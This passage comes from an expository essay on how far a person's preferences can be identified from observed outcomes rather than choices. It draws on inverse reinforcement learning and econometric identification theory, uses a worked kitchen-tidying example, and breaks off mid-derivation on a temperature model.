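# How much of human preference can be identified from observed outcomes alone

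## What is seen, what is hidden, and what counts as identifying a preference?

Economists and computer scientists usually infer what people want from what they choose. When a commuter pays extra for a faster train, the purchase is evidence of how much they value their time, and a researcher can estimate that value from many such purchases. Often, though, only the results of choices are recorded. A household robot may find the kitchen clean in the morning without having seen who cleaned it, or whether anyone did. Such outcome data list the states people reach, but not the actions, beliefs or intentions behind them. How much can be learned about preferences from outcome data is a question of identification, the study in statistics and econometrics of what could be established from an unlimited amount of a given type of data.

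Two research traditions have worked out most of the theory for an easier case, in which people's actions are recorded. Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), from machine learning, infers a reward, meaning a numerical score for what happens, from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have converged on similar mathematics. Both also start from data that record the state a person was in and what the person did there, whereas outcome data don't record what the person did.

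Economists have misread data with a missing column of this kind before. The price and quantity of a good depend on two hidden schedules, buyers' demand and sellers' supply. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits the economist Philip Wright with noticing in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. More records of price and quantity would not have exposed the mistake, because each showed only where the two curves crossed.

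### The kitchen

A person lives alone. Each night they either tidy the kitchen or rest, and nobody sees which. Each morning a learner (a person or machine whose task is to identify the resident's preferences) sees whether the kitchen is clean or messy.

Tidying does not guarantee a clean kitchen, because the person may miss a pan or make a snack at midnight. Resting does not guarantee a messy one, because on some nights nobody cooked. Let q1 be the chance of a clean kitchen after tidying, q0 the chance after resting, and π the chance that the person tidies on a given night. A clean morning can come about in two ways: the person tidied and it worked, which has probability πq1, or the person rested and the kitchen was clean anyway, which has probability (1 − π)q0. The two exclude each other, so the share of clean mornings is their sum:

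m = πq1 + (1 − π)q0

With q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.2 and π = 0.6, this comes to 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. A learner with enough observations will find that m is 0.62, but can't determine q1, q0 or π without other information.

Inferring preferences from choices requires a model of how the person decides. Let w be how much more the person values a clean kitchen than a messy one, as judged the night before, and let c be the effort of tidying in the same units. Tidying raises the chance of a clean kitchen by q1 − q0, so its net advantage over resting is w(q1 − q0) − c. Someone who always took the better option would tidy every night if this advantage were positive and never if it were negative. People are rarely this consistent. As Rawat and Rust point out, a model that allows only one best action per state cannot explain why different people in the same observed state do different things.

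The econometric repair is to give each option a private taste shock, which the person feels and the learner does not. On one night the person's back hurts; on another the smell of the sink is unbearable. Call the shocks ε1 for tidying and ε0 for resting. The person tidies when

wq1 − c + ε1 > wq0 + ε0,

which is the same as ε0 − ε1 < w(q1 − q0) − c. Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, with the longer tail on the right) of unit scale. The difference between two such draws falls below any number x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Putting the net advantage in for x gives

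π = 1/(1 + exp(−(w(q1 − q0) − c))).

With w = 2 and c = 1, the net advantage of tidying is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and π is 0.599, close to the 0.6 used above. This is logit choice, in which the odds of tidying over resting are the exponential of the difference in value. A small advantage therefore makes tidying slightly more likely than resting, and a large one makes it nearly certain.

Logit choice has several names and several explanations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call it Boltzmann rationality, the machine-learning name, and derive it for a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average. In dynamic discrete choice, the person always takes the best option, and their choices look random only because the learner can't see the shocks. Much of the IRL literature instead assumes that the person likes mixing their actions, and models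 this as a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the choice probabilities are. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy. But Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, when the scales are matched, the shock and entropy explanations imply the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of data, so even a complete record of the person's behavior could not show which one is true.

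The formula also relies on two conventions. The first sets the units. If the shocks had scale 2 instead of 1, w = 4 and c = 2 would produce exactly the choices that w = 2 and c = 1 produce now. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that, in models of travel, a researcher can rescale the reward freely as long as the noise is rescaled with it. So w = 2 means "twice the scale of the taste shocks", and comparing one person's w with another's requires an assumption about how noisy each person's choices are. The second convention is that the person's beliefs about q1 and q0 match the actual values in the kitchen. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption.

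### Many states and many actions

The kitchen is a very small Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. In general there is a set of states s and a set of actions a. The dynamics P(s'|s,a) are the probabilities that action a in state s leads to next state s'. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. The reward r(s,a) stands for the person's preferences, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that lie further off, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. Under logit choice the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

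Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s'), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The policy is π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a'), with the sum again over actions.

Discounting dropped out of the kitchen formula because the chances q1 and q0 are the same whether the kitchen was clean or messy the evening before. Tonight's choice therefore affects tomorrow morning and nothing after it, so all later terms are equal for tidying and resting, and they cancel (the discount for a single night is already inside w). If a clean kitchen were easier to keep clean, tidying tonight would also save work tomorrow, and γ would matter.

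The equation for m generalises too. Kang writes the probability of a full record, with states and actions, as a product: the probability of the starting state, and then for each step the policy's probability of the action times the dynamics' probability of the next state. Outcome data omit the actions, so the probability of a sequence of states is the sum of these products over every sequence of actions that could have lain behind it. Each action enters only one step of the product, which means the sum can be done a step at a time, and each step becomes

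K(s'|s) = Σ π(a|s)P(s'|s,a), summed over actions a.

The observed kernel K is the probability of the next state given the present one, averaged over actions. In the kitchen example, K(clean|clean) and K(clean|messy) both equal m.

For one person with a settled policy, a sequence of states can establish only K and the starting state, because any two combinations of policy and dynamics with the same K give every possible sequence the same probability. Many combinations share the same K. For example, if a kitchen's state each morning depends on the evening before, K has two free numbers, which are the chance of a clean morning after a clean one and the chance of a clean morning after a messy one. Those two numbers are determined by six others, two free numbers in the policy and four in the dynamics.

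### Four kinds of outcome data

Lewbel begins the analysis of identification by asking what we could learn from an unlimited amount of the type of data we have. For outcome data, the answer depends heavily on the collection method.

The most limited kind of observation is a single state, such as one look at one kitchen. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Shoes do not end up in a line on their own, so somebody presumably put effort into arranging them and cared about the result. A kitchen that is merely clean or messy provides much less information. Seeing it clean on one morning rules out only m = 0.

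A cross-section of states records each of many kitchens once. With enough kitchens, the learner knows what share are clean, but only as an average over households. Suppose half the households tidy on 90% of nights and the other half on 30%, all with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.2. Their clean rates are 0.83 and 0.41, which average to 0.62. The learner would find the same share if every household tidied on 60% of nights.

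Sequences of states show which state follows which. When many pairs of successive mornings from the mixed population just described are pooled, a clean morning follows a clean one 69% of the time but follows a messy one only 50% of the time, because a clean kitchen probably belongs to one of the tidier households. If all the households in this population had been alike, both figures would be 62%, so the pairs contain information that the cross-section did not. But a learner could misread the difference, because identical households in which a clean kitchen is easier to keep clean could produce the same two percentages.

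Tagging removes that ambiguity. If each sequence is long enough and tagged with its household, the learner can compute a separate clean rate for each household, such as 0.83 for one and 0.41 for another. Tags for the period also let the learner compare the same kitchen before and after a dishwasher arrives. Dynamic discrete choice assumes tagged data. In Rawat and Rust, for example, each trajectory has an index for the individual it belongs to.

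### From mornings to choices, and from choices to preferences

Inferring w from a record of mornings takes two steps. Inferring choices from outcomes requires knowing the dynamics. If the learner knows that q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.2, the mixture equation gives π = (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.6. Inferring preferences from choices requires a model of how people choose. Given logit choice, π = 0.6 implies only that 0.7w − c is about 0.4, which isn't enough to determine w and c separately.

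Lewbel describes identification as recursive in this way. Classical theorems show that a consumer's demand functions determine the consumer's indifference curves (the sets of bundles the consumer likes equally well), but they don't establish whether anyone can learn the demand functions. Similarly, most results about IRL show what can be inferred about the reward when the policy is known. With outcome data, the policy itself is uncertain.

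A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. Lewbel calls two values observationally equivalent if both are compatible with the same knowable facts, and a quantity point-identified if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from the definition common among statisticians, that different values of a parameter must produce different distributions of the data. In the kitchen example, π is point-identified when the learner knows q1 and q0 and they differ. If they are equal, tidying does not affect the mornings, so observing the mornings cannot show whether it happened.

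The identified set contains all the values that remain compatible with unlimited data and the assumptions. With π known to be 0.6, the identified set for the pair (w, c) is the line c = 0.7w − 0.4. The pairs (2, 1) and (4, 2.4) lie on it, and (2, 2) does not. So the learner has excluded nearly every pair without having found the right one. (With richer states there is more slack, including potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves behaviour in the same environment as it was.)

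Accepting a set as an answer is fairly recent. Molinari (2019), in *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the practice to the economist Charles Manski, who argued from around 1990 that identification is not all or nothing. In his approach, a researcher first asks what the data establish with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports what each one adds to the conclusions. For instance, a learner with only rough limits on q1 and q0 may still be able to put bounds on π. The approach is partly a defence against choosing a model's assumptions because they make the quantity of interest identifiable. Molinari recalls that Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned against this in 1950.

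Two quantities are confounded if they can change together without changing the distribution of the data. The policy and the dynamics are confounded in the kitchen example. With q1 fixed at 0.9, a person who tidies on 60% of nights, with q0 = 0.2, has a clean kitchen on 62% of mornings. A person who tidies on only 30% of nights but often eats out, so that q0 = 0.5, also has a clean kitchen on 62% of mornings (0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62).

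More mornings reduce sampling error, but they do not help the learner tell the two households apart. The standard error of the learner's estimate of m is about 5 percentage points after 100 mornings and about half a point after 10,000. But any run of clean and messy mornings, however long, has the same probability under both households, so a learner who began by thinking them equally likely must end by thinking so too. Kang concludes more generally that if two rewards imply the same distribution of data, no estimator that uses only those data can tell them apart. An estimator may still return a single number, but the choice among the equivalent values then comes from the prior or a software default. Telling the two households apart takes another kind of data, such as a month of camera footage.

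### What the word "preference" refers to

In this setting, a preference is a reward, given by the numbers w and c or, in general, by the function r. The reward, beliefs, a discount factor and a rule of choice together produce a policy. People have long disputed whether those numbers describe anything in a person's mind.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourists, who treat preferences and beliefs as constructs that redescribe patterns of behaviour, from mentalists, who treat them as real states that help to cause behaviour and are unobservable in the way electrons are. The behaviourist programme in economics goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop mental states altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson, but Dietrich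 and List think that behaviourism is still influential in economics and is the orthodoxy in some subfields.

Dietrich and List's main target is a 2008 paper by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. They reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) offers a careful defence of the behavioural side. Thoma concedes that describing the options a person takes themselves to be choosing between requires mentioning mental states, but argues that preference itself can still be understood as essentially a matter of behaviour.

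Outcome data pose a problem for both behaviourists and mentalists. A behaviourist who identifies preferences with choices still has not seen any choices, so they must make the first inference too. They also need the second inference, at least if preference includes what the person would choose in other circumstances. The pairs (2, 1) and (4, 2.4) both imply tidying on 60% of nights in the present kitchen. If the person starts cooking every evening, so that q0 falls to zero, the first pair implies tidying on 69% of nights and the second on 77%. Mentalists would describe the pairs as different states of mind and behaviourists as different dispositions to choose, but the record of mornings so far fits both pairs.

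## If every choice were seen, what would still be unknown?

Suppose the resident agrees to a camera in the kitchen. The learner now knows whether the resident tidied or rested each night, as well as what the kitchen looked like the next morning. Seeing the choices can't leave the learner worse off, because it could ignore them and use the outcomes alone. So anything about the resident's preferences that stays unknown with the camera is also unknown without it.

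A learner who sees every state and choice can find the policy and the dynamics by counting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the share of visits to state s in which the person takes action a converges to π(a|s), and the share of those cases that lead to state s' converges to P(s'|s,a). This works if every action keeps occurring in every state, which logit choice ensures as long as the person keeps returning to every state. Even when the policy and the dynamics are known, the learner still has to infer preferences from choices.

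### A person who always picks the best action

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, write it as a list R with one entry per state, and call the person's usual action in each state a1. The policy is optimal when, for every other action a,

(P1 − Pa)(I − γP1)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

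where P1 and Pa are the tables of transition probabilities under the two actions and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP1)⁻¹R lists how much each state is worth to someone who goes on taking a1 forever. So the condition requires only that a1 lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those a leads to. If R is constant, all states are worth the same and the two sides tie. A constant reward therefore rationalises any behaviour at all: to someone who is indifferent to everything, every action is a best action.

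Assuming that the reward isn't constant doesn't help much. If the resident tidies every night, the learner can conclude that 0.7w − c is at least zero, but half of all pairs (w, c) satisfy that. They include (2, 1), (200, 1) and (−1, −5), which describes a person who slightly prefers a mess but loves scrubbing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full range of possibilities. Any function of the state can serve as the value function. If each optimal action gets exactly the reward that produces this value, and every other action gets any reward too low to produce it, the new reward function has the same optimal actions as the old one.

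The problem persists when the learner watches several people of differing skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies this case, where the constant reward is still a candidate. The paper adds constraints to remove rewards that cannot distinguish better demonstrators from worse ones, but many candidates may remain.

Under logit choice, a constant reward no longer fits all behavior, because it implies that the person takes all actions equally often. A resident who tidies on 60% of nights therefore can't be indifferent. Inconsistent people reveal more than consistent ones under this model, because how often someone takes the worse option shows how close the two options are in value. The half-plane of candidates shrinks to the line 0.7w − c = 0.4. This extra precision is only as reliable as the assumed model of the inconsistency.

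### Potential shaping

Why a line, and not a point? Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward r by

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')],

where E averages over the next states that follow action a in state s. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed that this change, potential shaping, never alters which actions are optimal. Kang gives a short proof that it doesn't alter logit choices either.

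The proof starts from a guess, which is that shaping raises the value of every action by the potential of the present state, so that Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). If the guess is right, then

V'(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a) + Φ(s)) = V(s) + Φ(s),

because exp Φ(s) is a common factor of every term in the sum. Now put V' into the equation that defines the value of an action under the new reward:

r'(s,a) + γE[V'(s')]

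= r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] + γE[V(s')] + γE[Φ(s')]

= r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] + Φ(s)

= Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

So the guess, Q(s,a) + Φ(s), solves the equation, and it is the only solution. If the largest difference between two solutions is d, putting both through the equation shows that they differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero. The choice probabilities are then exp(Q(s,a) + Φ(s)) divided by the sum of these terms over actions. The factor exp Φ(s) cancels from the numerator and denominator, which leaves the old policy.

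The potential Φ lowers tonight's reward by γΦ(s'), where s' is the state the person is about to enter. When they arrive, Φ(s') is added back, which is worth exactly γΦ(s') tonight. Over a lifetime, all of these terms cancel except the potential of the starting state, which the person's choices can't change.

### Taste or effort?

In the kitchen example, let the clean state have potential φ and the messy state potential zero. Shaping adds φ to the reward of being in a clean kitchen. It also subtracts γφ times the chance that the kitchen will be clean the next morning, which comes to 0.9γφ after tidying and 0.2γφ after resting. The value of a clean kitchen as judged the night before, w, therefore rises by γφ. The unpleasantness of tidying relative to resting, c, rises by 0.7γφ, so 0.7w − c doesn't change. The earlier pairs (2, 1) and (4, 2.4) differ in this way, with γφ = 2.

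Suppose a resident tidies on exactly half of all nights. The log odds of tidying are then zero, so we can infer only that 0.7w = c, even from a complete record of states and actions. Two people with different preferences could produce the same camera footage. One is indifferent to both the kitchen and the work (w = 0, c = 0), so taste shocks alone decide whether they tidy. The other badly wants a clean kitchen and hates tidying almost as much (w = 10, c = 7). A robot that tidied for them with the same success rate would be worth nothing to the first person and 7 units a night to the second.

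Taste and effort are confounded in this kitchen because the person can improve the chance of cleanliness only by tidying, so they weigh the two together in every choice. Cao and colleagues describe the general problem as disentangling immediate rewards from preferences over future states, and prove that observing choices in a second, sufficiently different environment can solve it.

### The ambiguity has exactly this size

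Shaping might have been one of many ways to change a reward without changing behaviour. For a fixed environment and discount factor, it is the only one under logit choice. The argument takes two steps. Taking logs in the formula for the policy gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and writing out Q(s,a) and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

If two rewards r1 and r2 lead to the same policy, each satisfies this equation with its own value function, V1 or V2. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels log π(a|s) and leaves r1 − r2 = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')], where Φ = V1 − V2, so the two rewards differ by potential shaping.

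Cao and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function V, exactly one reward produces that policy with V as its value function. They also show by counting why this is unsurprising. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) free ones, because the probabilities in each state must add to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one per state. In the kitchen, the two unknowns are a constant added to every reward, which is harmless, and the trade between taste and effort.

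Econometricians had reached the same result two decades earlier, in different terms. John Rust showed in 1994 that models of dynamic discrete choice are in general not identified, and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed how much is left unidentified. Given the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks, and the person's current and future preferences over one reference action, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data. Changing any of these assumptions gives another set that fits equally well. The preferences over the reference action amount to one free number per state, the same count as in the result above.

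Magnac and Thesmar show that, with the discount factor and the shock distribution fixed, choices determine how much better it is to take an action now and the reference action next time than to take the reference action both times, acting optimally after that. In the kitchen, this is the value of tidying tonight and resting tomorrow, compared with resting on both nights. It equals 0.7w − c, or 0.4 for the resident who tidies on 60% of nights. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) extends this result to whole policies. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy that begins from the same starting states, so differences in value between policies are point-identified as long as the environment stays the same. A learner can therefore know how much better tidying every night would be for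 the resident than never tidying, without knowing whether cleanliness matters to them.

To compute such differences, van der Laan and colleagues use an odd but convenient reward, the logarithm of the policy itself. The equation above gives this reward when V is zero everywhere. For the resident who tidies on 60% of nights, it assigns −0.51 to tidying and −0.92 to resting, whatever state the kitchen is in. Taken literally, these values describe someone who doesn't care about cleanliness and mildly prefers tidying to resting. The logarithm of any logit policy is a reward that fits it, much as the constant reward fits any optimal policy, so a good fit proves little about motives.

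### Choosing one reward from the many

The usual remedy in econometrics is an anchor action, whose reward the researcher assumes is known in every state. Kang shows that the ratio of choice probabilities gives the difference in value between any action and the anchor, and that the anchor's known reward gives an equation for V with a single solution. V then gives every remaining reward. In Rust's study of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and its payoff is the cost of a new engine.

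Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair if the aim is to reproduce choices in the present environment. In the kitchen example, however, using resting as the anchor means giving it a reward of zero in both states. Resting in a clean kitchen then has the same reward as resting in a messy one, so the researcher has assumed that cleanliness is worth nothing. The method returns a pleasure of 0.4 in tidying, even if the true pair is (2, 1). An anchor adds information when it is a known quantity, such as the price of an engine, but a zero picked for convenience is only a convention, and the resulting numbers should not be read as a description of what the person likes.

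Another approach is to prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches the consistent rewards for ones that are sparse, meaning mostly zero, or have low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate the whole table. This is reasonable when an engineer has grounds to expect such a reward. In the kitchen example, though, choosing the reward with the fewest non-zero entries produces a tie. The reward for a person who values cleanliness at 0.57 and is indifferent to tidying has two non-zero entries out of four, and so does the reward for a person who is indifferent to cleanliness and values tidying itself at 0.4.

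Recent papers have shown that the result holds in larger settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, with added freedom in the reward for state-action pairs that the person never visits. It also proves that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recorded trajectories. The paper measures this error by the curvature of the function that the learner minimises, and that function is flat in any direction that leaves behaviour unchanged. In the kitchen example, the guarantee would cover 0.7w − c but not where on the line the estimate lands. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limit for robots that learn manipulation from demonstrations.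 Its method ranks the actions within a state exactly, but comparisons between states contain an unknown offset.

### When only states matter

If the learner assumes that reward depends only on the state, the act of tidying carries no penalty. In the kitchen example, c is then zero, and 0.7w = 0.4 gives w = 0.57, which rules out all the other combinations of w and c on the line.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't always identify it. Two state-only rewards that lead to the same policy must differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] for some potential Φ, and this difference can't depend on the action because neither reward does. So the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action the person could take. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identified up to an added constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones with this property.

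The kitchen example passes this test. The expected potential of the next morning is 0.9Φ(clean) + 0.1Φ(messy) after tidying and 0.2Φ(clean) + 0.8Φ(messy) after resting. The difference is 0.7(Φ(clean) − Φ(messy)), which is zero only if the two potentials are equal. If tidying and resting led to a clean kitchen with the same probability (q1 = q0), the difference would be zero for every potential, and no potential could be detected from choices.

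With a third state, this no longer holds. Suppose that a kitchen which isn't clean is either cluttered or dirty. Tidying gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for clean, cluttered and dirty, and resting gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the three states have potentials of 0, 1 and −1, the expected potential is zero after either action, so the learner can raise the reward of clutter by 1 and lower the reward of dirt by 1 without changing any choice probability. The resident's choices depend on how much they prefer a clean kitchen to the average of the other two states. They don't show whether the resident prefers clutter to dirt, because the two are equally likely after either action.

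The same goes for anything the person can't influence. If the state includes the day of the week, a potential that depends only on the day has the same expected value tomorrow whatever the person does tonight, so a love of Saturdays can't be detected from their choices. When transitions are deterministic, or when the available actions are varied enough, Cao and colleagues turn the condition into a check on a diagram that links two states if the person could reach either in one step from some common state. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states.

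Kang applies similar reasoning to adversarial IRL, an algorithm designed to learn a state-only reward and a potential together by training a classifier to tell a person's behaviour from an imitator's. Even after perfect training in a deterministic environment, the learned score equals log π(a|s), which could be estimated by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. Splitting the score into reward and potential also requires assuming that the reward is state-only and that the links connect all the states. With random transitions, the algorithm again needs the condition on expected potentials.

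The learner can partly test whether a reward is state-only. In the kitchen, tidying has the same effect after clean and messy evenings, so a state-only reward implies the same tidying rate after both. If the camera shows tidying after 70% of messy evenings and 50% of clean ones, no state-only reward fits. But passing the test is only weak evidence that the reward is state-only, because the resident with w = 2 and c = 1 also passes. A learner who assumes c = 0 will estimate that resident's w as 0.57 instead of 2. For the resident with w = 10 and c = 7, the same learner will conclude that cleanliness doesn't matter to them.

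### A known last day

When a problem ends on a known date and its reward stays the same from day to day, observed choices can sometimes identify the reward without the assumption that actions carry no penalty. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied deterministic problems of this kind, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to random transitions.

If the resident knows they are moving out tomorrow and doesn't care how they leave the kitchen, tidying tonight brings no benefit, so the log odds of tidying are −c. The indifferent person still tidies half the time, while the person with w = 10 and c = 7 tidies less than one time in a thousand. Choices on the last night therefore reveal c, and choices on earlier nights then reveal w. The general theorem requires that the person can reach every state by a common date and that the person's possible plans differ enough in how much time is spent in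 each state. The learner also needs many records of people moving out, since each stay has only one last night.

Magnac and Thesmar, however, conclude that a terminal date does little to solve the problem. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' result, because Magnac and Thesmar let preferences change from one period to the next. The records would then also fit a resident whose dislike of tidying happened to peak on the final night. Kim and colleagues' result therefore depends on the reward staying constant, an assumption that the deadline makes useful. Someone's tastes may not stay constant during the week they move house.

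### Rewards that depend on what happens next

Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the next state as well, as r(s,a,s'), which adds another kind of freedom. Only the expected reward of an action affects choice, so a learner can move reward between the action's possible results as long as the average stays the same. If tidying fails to get the kitchen clean a tenth of the time, for example, a reward of −1 for the effort every time has the same average as a reward of 0 when the kitchen turns out clean and −10 for the disappointment when it doesn't.

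The difference matters once the environment changes. If a better sponge made tidying work every time, the expected penalty would still be 1 on the first account but would fall to zero on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the transition probabilities for a state and action change, rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly can give that state and action any expected value in the new environment. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, because a reward r(s,a) cannot be redistributed across next states.

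Their paper catalogues what stays free under many kinds of data, on the assumption of unlimited observations and a correct model of the person. The main cases are these:

| What the learner observes | What can still change in the reward |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A logit policy | Potential shaping, and moving reward between next states |
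| States and actions generated by a logit policy | The same, plus the reward of transitions that the person can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour | Only the reward of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons between short stretches of behaviour | The scale at least, and the reward of impossible transitions |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones for the same reason that logit choosers reveal more than perfect ones. A learner with the right model of the noise can infer how strongly a person prefers one thing to another from how often they contradict themselves.

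### What the researcher has to supply

All of these results take the discount factor as given. In the kitchen example it is part of w, so a w of 2 could belong to someone who values a clean morning at 4 and discounts by half overnight, or to someone who values it at 2.02 and barely discounts. Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by Manski that for any model of a forward-looking person, another model predicts the same choices for a person who cares only about the present. Using the logarithm of the policy as the reward gives such a model, because it makes the value of every state zero, and multiplying zero by any discount factor leaves the choices unchanged.

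An extra assumption can determine the discount factor. Suppose the learner is sure that the quantity Magnac and Thesmar identify, the gain from taking an action now and the reference action next time, is the same in two observed states. The discount factor is then the only unknown in a linear equation, and the learner can solve for it unless its coefficient is zero. But choices alone can't show that the gain is the same in both states, so the learner must have another basis for the assumption.

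The distribution of the taste shocks is another assumption, and it affects the relative sizes of the inferred preferences. Suppose the resident tidies after 99% of messy evenings and 60% of clean ones. Under the logit model, the advantage of tidying is about 11 times as large after a messy evening as after a clean one. If the difference between the shocks followed a normal distribution instead, the same percentages would make it about 9 times as large. Changing the units wouldn't alter either ratio, and the learner can't tell from the two percentages which distribution is right. Even less can be identified if the learner doesn't know how reliably the person picks the better option.

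*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that adding a constant to every reward makes no difference when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. But if the resident can choose to move out, and the rewards stop when they do, an extra unit of reward for every night in the flat gives them a reason to stay.

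## How can the environment's dynamics pass for preference?

Without the camera, the learner loses the dynamics as well as the choices. It can't count how often tidying led to a clean kitchen, because it doesn't know on which nights the resident tidied. Suppose it finds the kitchen clean on 55% of mornings. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | q1 | q0 | π | What follows for w and c | Clean mornings if nobody tidied |
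|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying has no effect | 0.55 | 0.55 | anything | nothing | 55% |
| Tidying decides everything | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | w − c = 0.20 | 0% |
| Tidying has partial control | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7w = c | 20% |

If tidying has no effect, perhaps because a cleaner comes before dawn on some days and builders come on the others, we can't tell from a record of mornings whether the resident loves a clean kitchen, hates it or never notices it. If tidying fully determines whether the kitchen is clean, each clean morning follows a night of tidying, so a record of mornings is as informative as a record of choices. If tidying has only partial control, the record fits both the indifferent person from before (w = 0, c = 0) and the one who badly wants a clean kitchen (w = 10, c = 7).

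The last column shows why the learner is stuck. A clean rate is evidence of what someone wants only when compared with the rate that would have occurred without them, and the learner doesn't know of any night when no one tidied. Jeon and colleagues' row of shoes is informative because everyone already knows how shoes lie when no one arranges them.

### Four unknowns and one equation

Putting logit choice into the mixture equation gives

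0.55 = q0 + (q1 − q0) / (1 + exp(−(w(q1 − q0) − c))).

This is one equation in four unknowns, w, c, q1 and q0, so three of them can vary. Any choice of w, c and a gap q1 − q0 between 0 and 0.45 determines how often the resident tidies, and the equation then gives the q0 that produces 55% clean mornings. Both q0 and q1 always fall between 0 and 1.

So assuming that tidying has some effect doesn't help much. Even a learner who knew that tidying raises the chance of a clean kitchen by exactly 45 percentage points could not rule out any pair (w, c).

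Even if the learner assumes a state-only reward, it can't tell from outcomes alone whether the resident likes or dislikes a clean kitchen. With observed choices, the same assumption reduced the line of candidates to a point. Suppose c is zero and the gap is still 0.45. A resident with w = 2 tidies on 71% of nights, and has a clean kitchen on 55% of mornings if q1 = 0.68 and q0 = 0.23. A resident with w = −2, who prefers a mess, tidies on 29% of nights, but also has a clean kitchen on 55% of mornings if q1 = 0.87 and q0 = 0.42.

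The problem is just as bad with more states. Any observed kernel K(s'|s) could come from dynamics in which actions make no difference to what happens next, so that P(s'|s,a) = K(s'|s) for every action a. Averaging over the actions then gives K under any policy. Every reward leads to some policy, so without recorded actions every reward fits the data, and so does every discount factor and every rule of choice. *FP-IRL* (Huang, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) makes a milder version of this point about inverse reinforcement learning with recorded actions. It notes that many more pairings of reward and dynamics can explain the same behaviour when the dynamics are unknown.

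The result doesn't require actions to have no effect. If K gives every next state some probability, then for any reward and any pattern of small enough differences between the actions' effects, some dynamics have that pattern and still average to K. (A fixed-point theorem guarantees a policy consistent with both the reward and the average.) To learn anything about the reward, the learner needs information about the dynamics, or a variable that changes people's choices without changing the effects of those choices.

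### Strong preference or little noise?

A cross-section leaves even more open than a sequence does. Consider the kitchen's temperature, x, and let U(x) be how much the resident likes it. The resident keeps adjusting the heating, so the temperature drifts towards values they prefer, and drifts faster where U is steeper. Meanwhile draughts and cooking knock it about at random. A standard way to write this is

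dx = U'(x)dt + √(2D)dW,

where W is random noise and D is its strength.

Over time the temperature settles into a stable distribution with density p(x). Drift carries probability towards preferred temperatures at the rate p(x)U'(x), and noise carries it from crowded temperatures to empty ones at the rate −Dp'(x). In the long run the two cancel, which means that p'(x)/p(x) = U'(x)/D, and therefore

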